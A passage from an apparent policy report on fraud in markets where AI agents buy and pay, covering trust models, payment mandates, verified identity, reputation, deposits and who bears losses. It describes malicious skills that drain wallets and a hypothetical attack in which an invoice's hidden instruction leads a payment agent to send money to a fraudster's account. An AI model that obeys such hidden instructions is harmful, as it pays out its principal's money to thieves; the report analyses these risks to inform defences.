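Nobody knows how often buyers exploit these flaws. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* found that 38% of the hosts in Coinbase's catalogue sold several services at the same price, which may lead a server to accept a payment for one service as payment for another. The figure does not show how often this happened. Blockchain records show almost no failed payments and no authorisation that went through twice, but this does not mean theft is rare, because unpaid deliveries are not recorded there. To detect theft, sellers would have to compare their own delivery logs with their income. In one bug report from a live system, four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of payment, which could have been an accident.

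Victims of malicious skills may also not notice their losses, or may not link them to the skill. Someone whose wallet is emptied in May may never connect the theft with a spreadsheet add-on installed in March.

Case reports are a poor basis for comparing the safety of open and closed systems. Any researcher can download and search the skills on ClawHub, but outsiders can't search a company's private directory, and the company may prefer not to disclose an incident. Open systems would therefore produce more public reports even if both kinds were equally dangerous.

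## Proposals for verified identity, vetted entry and liability

Most of the cheats described so far could escape punishment because nobody knew who operated them. Banks, standards bodies and researchers have proposed verifying who operates each agent, admitting only approved agents to some markets, and deciding in advance who pays when a fraudster deceives an agent. Few of these ideas have been tested. Deposits and payment limits worked fairly well in simulations, and ratings did badly on a live registry, but there is hardly any evidence on whether verified identities reduce fraud between agents.

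### Six kinds of trust

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) divides the grounds for trusting another agent into six kinds. A claim is an agent's description of itself. A brief is a signed credential for an agent's identity or abilities, usually issued by a third party. A proof is evidence that a buyer can check by computation, such as a digital signature. A stake is money that an operator loses if its agent breaks the rules. Reputation is a record built from other parties' feedback. A constraint is a technical limit on what an agent can do.

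The examples in the table come from A2A, ERC-8004 and AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google, PayPal and others introduced in 2025.

| Kind of trust | Example | What a cheat has to do | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A2A's agent card | Write something false | Buyers who believe it |
| Brief | The security certificate of a seller's web address in A2A | Fool the issuer, steal a key, or earn the credential and then cheat | Applicants, who pay and wait for checks |
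| Proof | AP2's signed payment mandate | Cheat in a part of the deal that the proof leaves out | Whoever has to produce and check it |
| Stake | Deposits from those who re-run a seller's work in ERC-8004 | Escape detection, sway the judge, or gain more than the deposit | Honest agents with little money |
| Reputation | ERC-8004's ratings | Buy ratings, or behave well until a large order comes | Newcomers, and buyers who take the time to rate |
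| Constraint | AP2's rule that agents don't handle card details directly | Cheat within the limit, or find a flaw in the software | Buyers, whose agents can do less |

Hu and Rong conclude that none of the six is enough alone and recommend combining them. A combination helps most when its parts fail in different cases. Suppose a buyer uses three checks that each miss a fifth of frauds. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of frauds get past all three, but if all three miss the same frauds, 20% do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) set the same condition for their layered defences in *Distributional AGI Safety*. A market for translations could easily fail to meet it, because bad ratings, lost deposits and withdrawn credentials all depend on somebody noticing that no human reviewed the pump manual. A translator that hides this well avoids all three penalties.

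Hu and Rong would also demand more evidence as the possible harm rises. A claim or a credential would be enough for reading public data. Small reversible payments would need signed instructions, receipts and a small refundable deposit. Actions that could do more harm would need fresh proof for every transaction and a deposit matched to the worst possible loss, and life-critical ones would need human oversight as well. An agent that judged harm by price would treat the $28 pump manual as a minor purchase, even though a wrong torque value in it could wreck a machine.

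Hu and Rong did not test this design, and parts of it barely exist. In ERC-8004, the validation registry is meant to provide proof and stake, but Xiong and colleagues later found no working version of it.

### What a payment mandate proves

AP2's main safeguard is the mandate, a record of what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. The parties involved sign it, and the agent presents it with the payment. For the pump manual, the mandate could set a $40 limit, describe the chosen offer, and note whether a person was present when the agent paid.

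If the agent tries to spend $60, the payment system has grounds to refuse. If the pump maker later denies having ordered a translation, the seller can produce the mandate. As Hu and Rong point out, a mandate shows that the customer authorised the payment, but not that the agent reasoned correctly in making it. It also doesn't make the seller's promises true, but it could preserve them. If the signed description of the offer includes "review by a certified translator", the pump maker has much better evidence than a chat log when the bolt fails.

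In the Ethereum forum thread on ERC-8004, one participant adds that a mandate doesn't prove which program used it. The pump maker may have authorised a careful agent, but a thief with the right key could spend the $40 through a different agent.

EMVCo (2026), which manages technical specifications for card payments, published a draft framework in September for establishing that a customer authorized an agent, especially when the authorization has to last over time. But according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, all four global card schemes have also launched their own frameworks, so merchants have to choose between them before the standards settle.

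### What a verified identity establishes

Verifying an agent's identity starts with checking that a company exists and that the applicant may act for it. The company then links a cryptographic key to its agent, and the agent signs its messages with that key. A buyer can tell from the signature that the sender had the company's key. If the key was stolen, the buyer can identify only the company, which is also a victim, and not the thief. The same problem arose when an attacker used a stolen access token to add malware to real developers' code.

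Tomašev and colleagues propose binding each agent to its legal owner. Their main concern is that dangerous abilities might emerge from large networks of agents, where it is hard to tell who is accountable. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes binding more to an agent's identity, including its software version, its authority over a wallet, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. Hu and Rong would put an agent on probation again after every major update, because its operator can switch to a cheaper model after earning good ratings.

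Knowing who owns an agent makes it possible to punish fraud. In the pump example, the translator gains about $19 by skipping the human review. If buyers discover one such fraud in twenty, the penalty for each discovered fraud must exceed $380 to make skipping the review unprofitable. A company with a known address may owe compensation for a broken machine, and the compensation could easily exceed that amount. The pump maker would still have to find the cause of the damage and pursue a company that may be on another continent.

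Verified identity also lets a regulator or platform add up losses that are too small for anyone to pursue alone. Suppose 50,000 buyers lose 26 cents each, spread across 300 wallets. None of them will go to court. But if all 300 wallets belong to one registered company, that company can be fined for a $13,000 fraud.

Requiring a legal identity makes new names more expensive, but a cheat can still register another company. If setting up a company and passing the checks costs $200, a cheat who gains $19 from each skipped review can cover that cost after eleven reviews. Honest newcomers have to pay the same $200 before their first sale.

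Hu and Rong write that "verifiable identity is not the same as trustworthiness". A properly registered translation company may still run a poor model. If it does, the buyer can use the company's verified identity to direct a complaint. Before the purchase, that identity is useful only as a sign that the seller has something to lose.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a prototype identity system for agents. One service manages registrations, another lets agents look each other up, and a third keeps an auditable log of registrations and later changes. A buyer could check such a log to see whether an agent with excellent ratings had just changed owners. The designers built the prototype to test feasibility, so it shows that agents could look up identities but not that they would cheat less.

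In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced a shared "know your agent" framework. According to Forkast, it is meant to trace operators across the three companies' networks, set common certification requirements and monitor transactions continuously. Monitoring could catch some sellers that pass the entry check and cheat afterwards, but it would also let the companies see in detail who buys what.

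### One name per person

Proof of personhood is a narrower check, which shows that a different person stands behind each account without revealing who that person is. An issuer checks each applicant, perhaps with an identity document or an iris scan, and rejects anyone who already has a credential. The credential gives its holder a single pseudonym in each market, much like the free but irreplaceable names that Friedman and Resnick proposed. A market that bans a pseudonym can therefore expect its holder to stay out.

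This would make false ratings much more expensive. Ten of them now cost less than 3 cents on Base. If the cheat had to rent ten real people's credentials at $5 each, the same ratings would cost $50, more than it gains from one skipped review. But the ratings would keep attracting customers, and the cheat would recover the $50 by its third fraud. The protection from proof of personhood depends heavily on how many people would rent out their credentials and at what price.

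Personhood credentials are also an awkward fit for agents, because a market would have to attach ratings and bans to the people who run the agents. A company isn't a person, and if its employees used their own credentials, a dishonest firm of fifty people could have fifty names. The credentials help mainly against Sybil identities and whitewashing. Knowing a seller's legal identity helps a victim recover money, because a customer with a broken pump can't claim compensation from a pseudonym, even if the market can ban it.

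### Checking the work

Someone still has to check the quality of an agent's work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a reputation system that also records how thoroughly each job was checked. Each record lists the agent, the task, the method of checking, the result, the time and any later dispute or penalty. It also ranks the strength of the check. An automatic scan of code ranks below running tests on it, and both rank below review by an expert who is trying to break it. Each agent has a separate card for each kind of work, on which strong and recent checks count for more.

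In their example, a customer needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. Two agents are available.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging jobs | 500, with 92% success | 50, with 88% success |
| Security audits | 10 | 30, with 85% success |
| Who checked the audits | An automated scanner | Human experts |

A single overall score would favour the first agent. Under AgentReputation, the customer's software would ignore the debugging jobs and prefer the second agent. It could reject the first agent or accept it only with a larger deposit. The second agent seems the better choice, although its record implies about one failed audit in seven.

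Chishti and colleagues present this as a concept and report no test of it. A card has to combine expert reviews with automated tests, but checks are only ranked by strength, so the card's designer can't tell whether one review should count as much as two tests or two hundred. They list this as an open problem. They also expect some checkers to collude with agents, and suggest assigning checkers at random and having others repeat important checks.

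Someone also has to pay the checkers. Suppose a second translator charges $10 to read five of the pump manual's 20 pages. That adds more than a third to the $28 price, and if only one page contains an error, the check has a one in four chance of including that page. A market could check one manual in ten and spread the cost across all of them, at $1 per manual. The check would test whether the figures are right, but it wouldn't reveal whether a human had reviewed the original translation. The pump maker probably cares more about the figures.

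### Restricting entry or limiting losses

The main dispute is over who may enter the market. One approach admits only agents that a curated directory has approved or that have a verified legal owner. The other admits anyone but requires deposits and limits how much a buyer can lose.

The malicious skills on ClawHub are a good argument for requiring verified identity, because they had no verified owner to pursue. If operators had to identify themselves, buyers would rely less on their agents' ability to spot lies, and honest newcomers might need less probation.

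Verified identity can also remain useful after a deposit has been returned. A market can't reasonably hold a translator's deposit for years in case a badly translated manual causes a bolt to fail, but a registered company may still be there to be held liable when it does. Limiting the order to $28 doesn't solve this problem, because a bad manual can do more than $28 of damage to a machine.

A curated directory would still have to keep checking skills after approving them, because what a skill does can change, as in AIR's test. Tomašev and colleagues go further and would separate the whole market from the open internet and the real financial system. Agents would reach outside data through vetted channels, and people would approve financial transactions before they took effect. If each approval takes one minute from someone who earns $30 an hour, it costs 50 cents, almost twice the average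 x402 payment. Requiring approval may be reasonable protection against the dangers they have in mind, but it would end most of the current trade.

One argument for open entry is that vetting gives power to whoever approves participants. AP2 initially relies on lists of approved participants, and Hu and Rong warn that such lists slow newcomers and may concentrate power in a few platforms. A platform that also sells translations could delay a rival's approval or charge heavily for it. Even when a platform treats applicants fairly, vetting fees can keep out small sellers. A student whose translation agent earns $8 a job would have to complete 25 jobs to pay for a $200 identity check. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) records one industry participant's call for lighter regulation of early-stage and low-volume businesses.

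Another objection is privacy. If every agent carried its legal owner's name, competitors could track a company's purchases even more easily. Mastercard says its *Verifiable Intent* uses selective disclosure, which shows each party only the details it needs. This would only partly address the objection, because someone would still hold the full record for use in disputes.

Deposits and limits avoid much of this because they don't require the seller's name. An honest newcomer also gets its deposit back, but never recovers the cost of an identity check. But deposits exclude people too. Hu and Rong note that large ones favour rich operators, and whoever decides which sellers lose their deposits has some of a gatekeeper's power.

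The safeguards a market needs depend largely on how soon buyers can find out that a seller has cheated them. An agent that buys a weather forecast can check it the next day, so a deposit and a spending limit are probably enough, and verifying the seller's identity would be wasteful. An agent that buys a pump manual, whose errors may stay hidden for months, has more reason to insist on a seller it can find later. A single rule would therefore be either too strict for small data purchases or too loose for work that can cause serious damage.

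Hu and Rong suggest a similar division. They would tolerate pseudonyms where little is at stake, and require a legal identity or a "qualified pseudonym" where a mistake could be costly. An issuer could provide such a pseudonym by keeping the operator's real name on file and releasing it only in a serious dispute. This would protect privacy fairly well but make the issuer a gatekeeper. Having several issuers would reduce the power of each, but they would have to share the names of operators they had expelled, or a cheat could go from one to the next.

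### Who loses when an agent pays a fraudster

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, considers a very small business that lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing a hidden instruction for the agent to use new bank details. The agent follows it and sends the money, although the owner has not approved this payment or clicked on anything.

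The example is hypothetical, but fraudsters have already reached customers through AI. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley took down its website, criminals set up copies of it. In June, a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of them in answers to shopping questions. A person still had to make the purchase, but an agent with a wallet could have made it alone.

British law offers two routes to a refund, and RUSI finds that neither clearly covers the invoice. Banks must promptly refund payments that the customer did not authorise. But customers can consent in advance, and this business had told its agent to pay invoices, so the bank could argue that the business had authorised the payment. The other route, in force since October 2024, covers people, charities and very small businesses that a fraudster tricks into sending money. Its definition refers to a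 fraudster who manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and the rules don't specify whether that includes deceiving a consumer's software.

The wording of the agent's authority could decide the first question. If the business had authorised payments only to existing suppliers at verified bank details, a payment to a new account would fall outside its consent. If it had authorised the agent to "settle invoices below £1,000", the bank would have a stronger argument that the business had consented. An AP2-style mandate could record which authority the business gave, and payment software could block a transfer that fell outside it. The business's protection would still depend on how the form was designed, because many customers will accept a broad authority if it is the default.

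In September 2026, six banks published principles for purchases by agents. They want each transaction to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). The six included Bank of America and Capital One, according to Pizzolato's *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026). At present, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a conference panel's discussion of this problem.

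Such a record could help a customer whose agent exceeded its instructions, but it could also help a bank show that the customer had agreed to the payment. In the invoice example, the instruction and the payment might look consistent. The evidence of fraud is in the hidden text, so the record would also have to preserve what the agent read.

American banks seem to be making customers bear losses caused by AI agents. Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), a post by a British web agency, says that Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers in November that they were responsible for what outside agents did in their accounts. By early December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Under existing US law, no one can hold the agent itself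 responsible (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026), so a person or a company has to bear the loss.

There are arguments for making customers, agent suppliers or banks bear the losses from fraud. Customers choose how much authority to give an agent, and they may be careless if somebody always refunds them. But they can hardly judge how easily hidden text will fool a particular model, and models varied widely in Louck's tests. The agent's supplier is better placed to test for this and to replace a weak model. A bank can delay a first payment to an unfamiliar account.

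Banks and suppliers can also spread losses across customers. If one in every thousand £200 payments goes to a fraudster, a charge of 20p per payment covers the losses, and no single customer has to lose £200. It therefore seems sensible to protect small customers from most of the loss, perhaps leaving them a small share so that they still set careful limits for their agents.

The choice of who bears the loss would also affect how open the market is. A bank that must refund every deceived agent has good reason to block outside agents or let them pay only approved sellers, and an agent's supplier would have the same reason if it bore the loss. If customers bear it, banks and suppliers have less reason to restrict the market, but cautious customers may stay away. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, will have to deal with this trade-off. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory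 Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the regulator plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability.

Companies can settle some of these questions by contract. Members of a shared platform could agree in advance who refunds a deceived buyer, but strangers in an open market may have no such agreement. In a study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues find that companies can apply fewer controls on their own as their agents enter more open settings, and they identify standards for agent identity as one of the things still missing. The study makes no policy recommendations and excludes cases in which a person breaks rules they have agreed to follow, so it offers little guidance on an operator that joins a platform to defraud its members.

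Payment rules would probably not help the pump maker much in any case. Its agent paid the intended seller the correct amount for a purchase the company had authorised, and the lie was about the work. If the agent paid through x402, the money went from one digital wallet to another, and there may be no bank to ask for a refund. The pump maker would have to claim the $28, and the cost of any damage, from the translator's operator, if it could find out who that was.
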